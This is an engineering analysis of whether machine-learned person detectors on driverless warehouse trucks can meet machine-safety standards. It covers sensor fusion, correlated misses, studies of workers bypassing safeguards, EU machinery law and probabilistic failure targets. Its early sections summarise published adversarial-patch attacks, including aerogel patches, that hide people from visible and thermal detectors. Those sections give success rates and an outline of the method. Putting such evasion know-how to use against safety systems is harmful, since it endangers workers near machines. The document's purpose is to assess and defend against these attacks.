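An obvious remedy is to combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, since ink does not affect the thermal image and hidden insulation does not affect the ordinary one. According to *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023), physical attacks designed for one camera type do not work against detectors that use both. An attacker therefore needs a feature that appears in both images.

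In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) searched for a patch outline that would lower the confidence scores of both a visible-light detector and a thermal one. They cut the patch from white aerogel, which looks white to an ordinary camera and cold to a thermal camera. Their software started with circles, moved points on the edge to make new outlines, and kept those that most reduced the scores. It ranked each outline by its effect on the detector it affected less. The attacker needs to know only the scores, not how the networks work internally.

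An attack counted as successful only if the visible-light detector and the thermal detector both missed the person. A successful attack would therefore also defeat a machine that stops when either detector finds someone. In a digital test with 120 pairs of pictures, the success rate was 73.3 per cent against YOLOv3 and 69.2 per cent against Faster R-CNN. Circles, squares and other simple shapes of the same size in the same places succeeded in only 5.2 per cent of cases, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. Adversarial training reduced the success rate from 73.3 to 50 per cent.

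Wei and colleagues then fixed the aerogel to a person's clothes and filmed about 200 frames in each of several conditions. In the standard test, the person stood indoors, facing the cameras from 4 metres away.

| Condition | Both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 73.5% |
| Seen from 15 degrees to the side | 67.0% |
| Seen from 30 degrees to the side | 46.5% |
| 6 metres away | 71.0% |
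| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

The person moved by no more than about 5 degrees during each recording, so the frames are similar and provide little evidence about other people. The main digital results also come from two patches on each person, although the title refers to one. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), an extended version from the same project, reports that the outline looks distorted at large camera angles, which weakens the attack, and adds a correction for the distortion. The paper on the competing two-stage design also describes robustness as a remaining challenge for patches that target both cameras. These limits on the attack's effectiveness are not failed replications.

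The evidence that physical attacks work is weaker for a camera combined with lidar. Wei and colleagues write that earlier attacks across several types of sensor usually altered the recorded pixels or point clouds, and so do not transfer well to real objects. To deceive a truck's detector, a person would need something they could wear or carry that changed both the camera image and the lidar point cloud.

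### How the machine combines its sensors

Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the software uses it. In early fusion, one network receives the data from all sensors, or features computed from that data, and produces a single set of detections. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their results. Early fusion can pick up a faint outline that neither sensor would reveal alone, but the network may come to depend on one sensor.

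*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested this dependence by removing the lidar data from two networks that combine camera and lidar. Averaged over several kinds of road object, the AP of BEVFusion fell by 89 per cent and that of TransFusion by 95 per cent, although the cameras still worked. It would therefore be a mistake to count such a network as two redundant channels. Better designs can reduce the dependence. In *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), a network that adjusts to the estimated reliability of each sensor still detected objects from the camera in examples where BEVFusion performed poorly without lidar.

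Late fusion does not guarantee redundancy either. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) examined Openpilot, a driver-assistance program that uses a camera and radar to follow the car in front. If the camera's confidence that a car was there fell below 50 per cent, the program ignored the car even when the radar had measured it correctly. In a simulation, this caused a collision that using the radar data alone would have prevented.

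The safest rule for the people near a machine is to let any channel stop it. Requiring all channels to agree reduces needless stops, but a single miss then keeps the machine moving. Suppose two channels each miss 1 per cent of people and each report a person in 1 per cent of empty scenes, with all errors independent. If either channel can stop the machine, the system misses 0.01 per cent of people and stops needlessly in 1.99 per cent of empty scenes. If both must agree, it misses 1.99 per cent of people and stops needlessly in 0.01 per cent of empty scenes.

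| Rule | People missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel can stop the truck | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both channels must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |

The second rule also makes an attack much easier, because the attacker needs to deceive only one of the two channels. A printed shirt that works only against the ordinary camera would defeat a truck even if its thermal detector were perfect. With three channels, a designer can require any two to agree. If each channel independently misses 1 per cent of people, the system misses about 0.03 per cent, and one faulty sensor cannot stop the truck by itself.

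### Misses that several sensors share

The 0.01 per cent figure comes from multiplying 1 per cent by 1 per cent, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses this multiplication to argue for separate sensing channels in automated vehicles, and warns that merging the sensors into one channel removes the independence. But separate channels can still fail from a common cause.

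Suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a worker mostly hidden by a pallet. In a million encounters, each channel misses 10,000 people, including 1,000 whom both miss for a shared reason. The other 9,000 misses in each channel are independent and coincide about 81 times, because 0.9 per cent of 0.9 per cent of a million is 81. The two channels together therefore miss about 1,081 people, or 0.11 per cent, compared with 100 people if all misses were independent.

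Improving one channel hardly changes this result. If better training halves the camera's misses to 5,000 but leaves the 1,000 shared ones, there are still about 1,036 people whom both channels miss. The money would be better spent finding out why both sensors miss the same people.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the relationship in a formula. If each channel fails with a small probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

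probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.11 per cent, as in the example. The second channel brings most of its theoretical benefit only when the correlation is about as small as p.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher error correlations in simple image tests. The errors of two networks that classified the same pictures of handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was still 0.58 when the networks also had different designs, starting values and training pictures. Giving five networks different views of three-dimensional digits lowered the average correlation to about 0.25. At least one of the five was then right in 97 per cent of cases, compared with close to 100 per cent if their errors had been independent. Gottschalk and colleagues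 caution that these results do not apply directly to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on real sensor data from the same road scenes in the nuScenes dataset. They recorded which of the two found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures by multiplying the two miss rates.

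| Result | People, all distances | All objects within 10 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Both found the object | 28.4% | 70.9% |
| Only the camera detector found it | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Only the lidar detector found it | 20.8% | 13.5% |
| Neither found it | 37.1% | 5.2% |
| Neither, if misses were independent | 29.4% | 2.9% |

Combining the detectors helped. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector alone missed 15.6 per cent of objects and the camera detector 18.7 per cent, but both missed only 5.2 per cent. That is still almost twice the share expected if their misses were independent. The figures imply a correlation between the misses of about 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.31 for people at all distances. Part of the higher value reflects distance, because both detectors miss faraway people more often.

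The miss rates would be too pessimistic for a truck. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, overlapped with an IoU above 0.3. If a pedestrian's box is 70 centimetres wide and the camera detector places it 40 centimetres too far away, the IoU is 0.27 and the person counts as missed, though the truck might have stopped. The correlation is more useful as a warning. Two much better detectors that each missed 1 per cent of people, with a correlation of 0.16, would together miss about 0.17 per cent, or 17 times the rate if their misses were independent. Nobody has shown that better detectors would have the same correlation, and it could be lower or higher.

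### Where shared misses come from

Some physical conditions can make different kinds of sensor fail together. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, and that this significantly increased safety violations in automated driving systems. Low sun through a loading door might do the same to a truck's sensors. If a camera, a thermal camera and a lidar are all mounted on the same side of the truck, a rack can hide a worker from all three. A sensor on the ceiling may therefore add more than another kind of sensor beside the first.

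Other causes arise in the software or the mounting. Possenti and colleagues point out that a delay can corrupt data before fusion, and that a sensor knocked out of position can still appear to work normally. Their fault simulator includes camera and lidar delays of up to 0.8 seconds. In that time a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 1.6 metres, so the software might place a worker well outside the protected zone. Time stamps can reveal the delay, and comparing positions reported by different sensors can reveal a shifted mounting. The simulator shows how these faults affect the data, but not how often they occur.

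Training can also make two channels fail together even when they share no hardware. Linder and colleagues trained lidar networks on labels that a camera-based detector had produced. If a truck used both detectors, they might miss the same kinds of people. Training each detector on separately collected and labelled data would reduce this risk, but people who are rare in one dataset may be rare in the other too.

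Showing that the remaining correlation is low enough takes a great deal of data. Two independent channels would meet the stereo-camera specification of about three misses in ten million if each missed no more than one person in about 1,900. Testing each channel against that rate would be far easier than testing the combined figure, but the manufacturer would also have to show that the channels are nearly independent. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, this takes roughly nine million trials with both channels, nearly as many as testing the complete system directly.

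A manufacturer can avoid this burden by pairing the learned detector with a laser scanner that meets the required performance level on its own. If either one can stop the truck, the learned detector can add protection for someone leaning into the route above the scanner's beam, and its misses do not weaken the scanner's safety function. The scanner will still make needless stops. If the manufacturer lets the learned detector shrink the scanner's detection zone or override the scanner, safety again depends on the detector's miss rate.

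## Whether deliberate evasion is foreseeable misuse at work

A laser scanner gives no protection once a worker disables it, even if it meets the required performance level. Workers often bypass safeguards, and European law requires machine builders to plan for this where it is predictable. The maker of a learned person detector must therefore judge which ways of evading it are predictable. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how often workers evade camera-based detectors, so the evidence comes from older devices.

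### How often workers bypass safeguards

The most detailed study comes from the German accident insurers. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, evaluated 940 questionnaires filled in during 2004 by people who worked in or supervised metalworking companies. About two-thirds were inspectors or safety specialists. On average, the respondents estimated that 37 per cent of protective devices were bypassed. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide this into 14 per cent permanently and 23 per cent temporarily. When Apfeld and colleagues asked for reasons, 43 per cent of the answers concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform, or higher output.

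These percentages are opinions rather than counts, but the insurers' inspectors also examined 202 actual cases in companies. About three-quarters had not required great effort, such as making or buying a tool, and the average bypass took about 12 minutes. Operators most often named a faster work process as the benefit, followed by a better view of the work and quicker removal of faults. A device bypassed for one particular task usually stayed bypassed when the machine returned to automatic operation. The inspectors recorded only cases they discovered or employees pointed out, so obvious ones are probably over-represented.

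Needless stops can quickly make a bypass worthwhile. Suppose a truck stops needlessly four times an hour, and each stop delays a worker by half a minute. Over an eight-hour shift the worker loses 16 minutes, more than the average bypass took.

Fear of injury does not reliably deter people from bypassing safety devices. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger from the bypassed devices at 4.2 on average, but the machines' operators rated it at only 2.5. Companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60 per cent of cases and expected it in about 14 per cent. In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown people how to bypass the device.

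A later survey by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) covered more industries. DGUV surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022 and published the results in 2024 as *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. Respondents estimated that safeguards were out of action on 27.2 per cent of machines, including 10 per cent permanently. This does not show an improvement since 2004, because the earlier figure counts devices rather than machines. In the wood and metal industries, the later estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. More than half of respondents nevertheless believed bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years. DGUV recruited them partly through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject.

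Both surveys found that workers bypass light barriers and similar devices less often than movable guards. In the later survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents reported frequent or permanent bypassing of movable guards, compared with 14.9 per cent for a group of devices that included light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. According to DGUV, this is because these devices hinder work less. A learned detector might share this advantage, but only if it rarely stops the machine needlessly.

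Evidence from other countries is similar. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) cites a survey of 300 Swiss companies, half of which had defeated protective devices. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a study for Britain's safety regulator, HSE, reports that managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools described the practice as the norm. HSE warns that the sample was small and that the results may not apply to the whole industry.

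Accident investigations give a rough idea of the harm from bypassing guards. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* (Chinniah, 2015) summarises a French analysis of 457 accidents with automated machinery over 20 years. Guards or other safety devices were present in 45 per cent of the accidents, and bypassing made up 30 per cent of the reasons they failed to prevent them. Multiplying the two suggests that bypassing played a part in about 14 per cent of all the accidents. The German respondents of 2004 put the share of workplace accidents due to bypassing at nearly a quarter. Bypassing is common enough for a manufacturer to expect it, although neither figure covers driverless trucks or learned detectors.

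### What manufacturers must foresee

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that the instructions do not intend but "which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines, has almost the same definition, except that the version Apfeld and colleagues quote refers to a use that the designer did not intend. Neither definition excludes deliberate acts, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss a bypass merely because the worker meant to do it.

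Under the Regulation, the manufacturer must include foreseeable misuse when determining the limits of the machine, then identify the hazards, estimate their probability and severity, and reduce the risk. As in ISO 13849-1, warnings to users come last. Protective devices must "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". A manual that forbids covering the camera is therefore not enough if a better design could prevent the danger.

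The definition of misuse may not cover someone who walks past a truck in a patterned jacket, because that person is not using the truck. The manufacturer still has obligations, because the Regulation's safety requirements also apply in "foreseeable abnormal situations" and protect anyone in the danger zone, whether or not they operate the machine. It makes little practical difference whether a lawyer calls ordinary behaviour near a truck misuse or a condition of normal use.

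Sabotage falls under a separate rule. Control systems must withstand intended and unintended external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The Regulation does not specify whether an employee counts as a third party. It also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in the software.

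Replacing the detector's network with a doctored version would clearly corrupt the software. A printed pattern is harder to classify because it changes the light that enters the camera but leaves the stored software and data intact. It is more naturally read as an external influence on the control system, which would make the foreseeability of the attempt decisive, though one could argue that the resulting picture is corrupted safety-critical data.

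The Regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a machine to meet every objective fully, but the machine must still approach each objective as far as possible. A manufacturer could argue that its detector does this, since no known defence stops all adversarial patterns. But a laser scanner already detects people in any printed shirt, so the manufacturer would have to explain why the safety function needed a learned detector at all.

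### How ISO 14119 treats incentives and everyday objects

The 2024 edition of ISO 14119 gives a more concrete test for interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when someone opens its guard. It defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with "readily available objects", that bypasses an interlock or makes it inoperative. Its examples include screws, keys, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. Ordinary tools such as screwdrivers and pliers also count, as do spare actuators, the parts that signal to the switch that the guard is closed.

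The standard covers interlocks on guards, not cameras, so it applies here only by analogy. By that analogy, tape over a lens is a foreseeable defeat, but a pattern that someone must compute and print is not, because it is not readily available. However, a finished patterned shirt in a locker would be similar to the example of a spare coded actuator in a drawer. Few workers could make the actuator, and computing the pattern took an expert, but using either takes no skill.

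Under ISO 14119, designers should also reduce workers' motive to defeat safeguards. An annex helps them assess how much easier each task would be without the safeguard. In an amendment to an earlier edition, ISO (2007) tied the extent of protective measures to the likelihood of an attempt and the risk it would create. Designers can therefore justify stronger measures against a tempting bypass than against one that offers workers no benefit.

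Haghighi and colleagues turned this approach into a tool for machines already in use. Five safety practitioners applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities in four plants in Quebec, and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82 per cent. The trial included only machines whose safeguards workers had already bypassed, so it does not show whether the tool can distinguish these from machines whose safeguards workers would leave in place. The designer of a new detector would need to know that.

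### Six ways to evade a detector

The same questions about motive, means and skill help sort the ways a person might escape detection. The entries below are judgements, because no survey has measured them.

| Case | Likely motive | Means | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or misaligned camera | Avoid stops, or avoid being filmed | Tape, a bag, a push | None |
| Person behind a carried board | Move the board | The board | None |
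| Patterned garment worn by chance | None | Ordinary clothes | None |
| Purchased anti-surveillance garment | Privacy or fashion | A shop | None |
| Custom-made pattern | Curiosity, a prank, or avoiding stops | A computer, a similar network, a printer | Considerable |
| Sabotage by an outsider | Harm or extortion | Access to the site or software | Varies |

Covering the lens is the clearest case of foreseeable misuse, since the motive is the most common one in the surveys and ISO 14119 lists the means. A well-designed detector treats a black picture as a fault and stops the truck, so a manufacturer can argue that fully covering the lens would defeat its own purpose. That argument is less convincing if a worker tilts the camera up until it shows only the upper shelves, or tapes over only the side where a coat on a hook keeps causing false alarms. The remaining picture then looks normal, and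 the detector finds no one in it.

A person behind a carried board is doing ordinary work. A human driver would stop for the board without seeing the person, and so would a truck with a laser scanner. The manufacturer may object that neither a camera nor a human driver can find a person hidden from view. That excuses a detector for failing to recognise the person, but not a truck that keeps going unless it recognises someone.

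An ordinary garment's pattern is unlikely to resemble a computed one by chance. In the laboratory experiments, random colours and ordinary camouflage hid far fewer people than the computed designs did, which supports a manufacturer's view that this risk is small. Yet some cars failed to detect wearers of reflective workwear, which had no computed pattern. Manufacturers can easily predict what people wear to work, so they have little reason to leave it out of the risk assessment. An employer could require plain clothes that the detector handles well, but visitors and delivery drivers would still wear their own.

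A purchased anti-surveillance garment is designed to confuse camera software, though usually not the software in a truck. Its wearer may want privacy or just like the look, and may not know that the truck has a detector. In the manufacturer's favour, such clothes are rare, and a pattern made for one network often fails against another. But wearing them takes no skill and no intention to trick the machine. How foreseeable this is depends on how popular the clothes become among people who enter warehouses, which could change during a truck's lifetime. A manufacturer can buy and test a selection at little cost, so failing to do so would be hard to justify.

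A camera may also give workers a reason to evade detection that a light curtain does not. If the employer uses the truck's pictures to check how fast people work, some may cover the lens or choose clothes that hide them. The German surveys were not designed to measure this motive. A manufacturer could weaken it by processing pictures inside the truck and deleting them at once, but workers would have to believe this was happening.

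A worker who wants to keep the machine running has less reason to use a custom-made pattern than any other method of evasion. Simpler options exist, and most of the bypasses that inspectors found in Germany needed no special materials. The pattern would also hide only its wearer, so the truck would still stop for colleagues and coats, whereas tape or a misaligned camera would prevent all of these stops.

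Someone might still make a pattern out of curiosity or to impress colleagues. In the 202 German cases, about 3 per cent of operators regarded bypassing as a sporting challenge. The operators rated the danger so low that it would be unwise to assume nobody would take the personal risk. One skilled person could also share a finished design with many others. These points show that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is readily predictable. The published experiments show that such patterns can work, but not that workers want to wear them. One well-documented workplace incident would be stronger evidence of foreseeability than another high success rate in a laboratory.

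**Sabotage by an outsider** is even less likely to involve clothing. The attacker would have to get a worker to wear a printed pattern and then step in front of a truck. Damaging the brakes would be more direct, and nobody expects a truck to remain safe after every kind of physical sabotage. An attack on the software deserves more attention, because anyone who could alter the neural network remotely might disable detection in a whole fleet. A manufacturer would find it hard to call such an attempt unforeseeable if the truck receives updates over a network.

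### What benchmarks leave out

Detection benchmarks normally include no labelled tests of these cases. Their images come from working, correctly aimed cameras, and their main results often exclude people who are mostly hidden. A manufacturer could therefore report high average precision while having no evidence about the misuse that the Regulation requires it to consider.

Research on attacks fills only part of this gap. It mostly covers computed patterns, which workers have little reason to use, and rarely covers misaligned cameras and carried boards, which are far more predictable. The DGUV Test procedure for construction machines includes a board, but the board hides only about a third of a standing person.

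For many of these cases, tests should measure the truck's response rather than the detector's miss rate. If a board hides someone completely, no detector can find the person from the picture, so the test should check whether the truck stops anyway. A tester could cover a quarter, half and all of the lens, turn the camera by 5, 10 and 20 degrees, and walk towards the truck behind a board. For each trial, the manufacturer would state in advance whether the truck must stop, slow down or report a fault. These tests would take a few days and need only simple materials such as tape. They would not provide a dangerous failure rate per hour, which also depends on how often workers do these things.

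### Reducing the motive and detecting the attempt

When DGUV asked which measures would best prevent bypassing, 72.4 per cent of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", more than any other answer. DGUV's examples include cameras that distinguish people from machinery. This is a serious argument for learned detectors. Suppose a laser scanner never misses anyone, but workers disable it 5 per cent of the time because of needless stops, while a learned detector misses 1 per cent of people but causes fewer needless stops, so workers disable it only 1 per cent of the time. The scanner would leave 5 per cent of people unprotected and the learned detector about 2 per cent.

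These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the comparison for real devices. The survey measured what safety specialists expect to work, not what happened after a company installed such cameras. The manufacturer also could not use a lower risk of bypassing to offset an inadequate performance level, because the safety function has to meet both requirements.

A manufacturer can gain some of the benefit of the learned detector without relying on it for safety. The truck could use the detector to recognise a crate early and plan a path around it, so that the crate never enters the scanner's stop zone. The scanner would still be able to stop the truck regardless of the detector's output, but would have to do so less often.

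Some tasks need a special operating mode. In the DGUV survey, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards. A worker who frees a jammed pallet may need to stand next to the truck while it moves a few centimetres. If the truck has no mode for this, the worker is likely to improvise a way around the safeguards. The Regulation allows a machine to run with a protective device disabled if the mode selector shuts off all other modes and the machine moves only while someone holds down a control. The risk must also be lower than in normal operation, for example because the truck can only move very slowly, and nothing that happens at the sensors may set off a dangerous movement.

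*Machinery interlock standard changes* (Dyson, 2015) explains that, for interlocks, ISO 14119 suggests placing the device out of reach, coding it so that substitute parts do not work, and testing it regularly for signs of defeat. All three measures can be adapted to cameras. A manufacturer can mount the camera behind a screwed cover and program the software to accept pictures only from a camera with the right digital key. At the charging station, the software can check that fixed marks on the wall appear where they should. If the camera has a 90-degree view and takes pictures 640 pixels wide, turning it by 5 degrees shifts a mark near the centre by about 28 pixels, which is easy to measure.

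A photograph of an empty cell in front of a fixed camera would pass this kind of check. To detect the photograph, the designer could place a small lamp in the camera's view, flash it in a random sequence, and have the software stop the machine if the flashes did not appear in the camera's image. But each additional check can cause false alarms, for instance when dirt hides a mark or the lamp fails. If these alarms stop the machine often, people again have a reason to defeat the safeguard.

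Camera checks do not help against patterned clothing, because the camera is working normally. To protect the wearer, or someone behind a board, the truck still needs a distance sensor that can slow or stop it regardless of the detector's output.

In companies where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that safeguards were out of action on 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. DGUV attributes this difference to the influence of managers. The cause could partly run the other way, since badly designed machines may lead workers to bypass safeguards and managers to tolerate it. A truck that records every covered lens and disabled sensor would make it harder for managers to claim ignorance, but only a design change would remove the needless stops that lead to many of these bypasses.

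## Whether worst-case failures count against a probabilistic safety target

A performance level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. An experiment with patterned clothing shows that a detector fails on certain inputs, but not how often those inputs will occur. The surveys of bypassed safeguards do not show this either. A manufacturer could therefore accept every published attack result and still claim PL d, arguing that hardly anyone wears such clothes near a truck. A critic could reply that no device with a known way of missing a person in plain view should be relied on to stop a machine. They disagree partly about what PFH_D measures and partly about whether a safety assessment should cover deliberate attacks.

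### Random and systematic failures

Manufacturers can measure the rate of random failures, such as a stuck relay. Systematic failures recur until someone removes their cause. For example, a program that miscalculates the braking distance of an empty truck does so every time, in every truck that runs it.

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, addresses both random and systematic errors in hardware but only systematic errors in software. Machine builders usually take a similar approach. They calculate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D) from hardware data and control software errors through rules for specification, review and testing. A detector that misses a crouching worker while its hardware works correctly does not fit easily into this scheme.

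Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, treats such errors as systematic and argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design faults that cause the failures. On this view, PFH_D describes only the camera, processor and other hardware, so a detector could have an excellent PFH_D and still miss 5 per cent of people. The manufacturer would have to address those misses through requirements for data, design and testing.

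Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland take the opposite view. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) describes machine learning as a form of statistics whose errors should count toward the permitted rate of dangerous random failures. Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measured value, normally distributed within each group, with a threshold. If the two averages are ten standard deviations apart and the threshold is midway between them, each kind of error has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the same as in the stereo-camera specification. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true distributions are known. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for people in warehouses.

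The white paper and *VEDLIoT* (2022), which describes a project on deep learning in connected devices, also reject the assumption that software has only systematic faults. Both attribute the change to the probabilistic nature of machine learning. But a trained network that has stopped learning always produces the same output for the same picture, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out. Chance enters through the pictures it receives. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the probability of failure as

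P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) P(x)

Here x is a possible input, P(x) is how often it occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Each miss is systematic because the same picture always produces it. Misses still occur at some average rate because workers appear in different clothes, postures and light.

The formula doesn't settle what PFH_D is meant to cover in a standard, since the program that miscalculates for empty trucks also fails at some average rate. But it does show where the disagreement about attacks lies. A successful attack proves that 1(x) equals 1 for certain inputs, but a safety target also depends on P(x), which the attack does not measure.

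### How rare the patterns would have to be

For a truck, the useful unit is an entry, meaning one occasion on which a person comes into its path. If some people wear a pattern that evades the detector, the average probability of missing an entry is

P(miss) = (1 − q) p₀ + q pₐ

The share of entries with an evading pattern is q, the probability of missing an ordinary person is p₀, and the probability of missing someone with the pattern is pₐ.

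Dividing an hourly failure limit by the number of entries per hour gives a limit per entry. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes this calculation for learned components, taking it from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors. The specification requires a probability of correct operation above 1 − L/D, where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. With ten entries an hour and the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the truck may miss at most one entry in 10 million.

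Suppose pₐ is 0.65 and the detector never misses anyone in ordinary clothes, so p₀ is zero. Then q must stay below 10⁻⁷ / 0.65, or about 1.5 entries in 10 million. To stay within that limit, a truck that ran continuously could meet someone in adversarial clothing no more than about once every 74 years. If misses of people in ordinary clothes used up half the allowance, that interval would double.

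These numbers are illustrative, since the ten entries an hour are invented and 0.65 is roughly the lowest success rate, across nine defences, of the one set of clothes that Zhang and colleagues filmed. The calculation also gives the detector the whole PL d allowance, leaving none for the brakes or the controller, and counts every missed entry as a dangerous failure even if the person steps aside.

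The same formula works for any condition that makes people harder to detect. The next table shows how often the detector could miss people in one such condition if it missed no one outside that condition.

| Condition | Assumed share of entries | Highest permitted miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evading pattern, extremely rare | 1 in 10 million | 100% |
| Evading pattern, very rare | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
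| Kneeling or lying worker | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reflective workwear | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 million |

A detector can meet PL d even if a certain pattern hides its wearer every time, as long as the pattern is rare enough. Missing one kneeling worker in 1,000, however, exceeds the limit a hundredfold. On these assumptions, ordinary but difficult conditions are a much greater obstacle to certification than computed patterns.

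### Pictures, entries and hours

Most attack experiments report success rates per picture, so these rates cannot simply take the place of pₐ. In Zhou and colleagues' filmed walks, YOLOv3 missed 86 per cent of frames but only 40 per cent of whole clips. With a pattern computed for single frames, it missed 71 per cent of frames and 4 per cent of clips. Using the frame rates as pₐ would limit q to 1.2 and 1.4 in 10 million, which makes the two patterns look almost equally dangerous. The clip rates give limits of 2.5 and 24 in 10 million, nearly a tenfold difference. Even a clip is only a rough substitute for an entry, because a truck that detects someone in the last frame may be too close to stop.

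Comparisons between error rates and safety targets often overlook differences in what each figure counts. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the error rate of a leading image classifier at about 1 per cent and compares it with limits for safety components. The paper also notes that a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car that may fail only once in 10⁹ images. That comparison is sound because both figures count images. Comparing a per-image error rate with an hourly limit requires a conversion. A truck's camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, most of them of empty aisles, while the ten people who enter in that hour may each appear in dozens. Neither the number of images nor the number of people is enough to show how many people the truck will fail to stop for.

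### Ten pictures of the same worker

At a miss rate of 5 per cent per picture, the probability of ten independent misses in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, which is a million times lower than the limit of one entry in 10 million.

But the worker wears the same clothes in all ten pictures. Suppose one worker in 1,000 wears something that makes the detector miss them every time, and the detector's misses are otherwise independent. The probability of missing a worker in all ten pictures is then about 1 in 1,000, roughly ten billion times higher than calculated, though the average miss rate per picture has hardly changed. A faster camera would not help either, because the worker would be wearing the same clothes in the extra pictures.

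Pai derives a formal safety requirement for the neural network in an aircraft braking system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign. The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. Assuming the images are independent, Pai uses the binomial formula to calculate that the network may miss the sign in up to about 12.4 per cent of images, and sets the requirement at 10 per cent.

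If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the system would miss about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the limit. But the network could also miss 10 per cent of images because it never finds one sign in ten, perhaps because the paint has faded, and always finds the others. It would still meet the requirement, but the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

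Pai assumes that successive images are independent when setting requirements, but acknowledges that they are not and warns engineers not to use the assumption to verify those requirements. Pai also requires the complete system to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 operations. Testing against this requirement would expose the network that never finds faded signs, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets it would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. Similarly, a truck manufacturer can assume that pictures are independent when choosing a design, but must test complete entries to show that the design works.

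### Whether a successful attack disqualifies a detector

If one failing input, however rare, were enough to exclude a learned detector, the same rule would exclude every protective device. A laser scanner can miss a mirror-like surface, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people can also deceive hand-written programs and human guards.

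A better argument is that q can change suddenly. A relay wears according to physical laws, so its past failure rate is a reasonable guide to next year's. The frequency of patterned clothing depends on people, who copy one another and may learn that a pattern works. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each run 4,000 hours a year, the limit in the worked example allows about six evading entries a year. One worker who wears an effective shirt for one shift and crosses a truck's path ten times would exceed the fleet's limit for the year.

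Braband and Schäbe accept a learned system only if its behaviour is predictable in a statistical sense. A manufacturer can hardly claim this for a frequency that one popular shirt could multiply within weeks. It would have to show either that such a change is very unlikely or that the truck stays safe when it happens. It also cannot publish a complete list of the patterns that deceive its network, whereas a scanner's manufacturer can publish a minimum reflectance.

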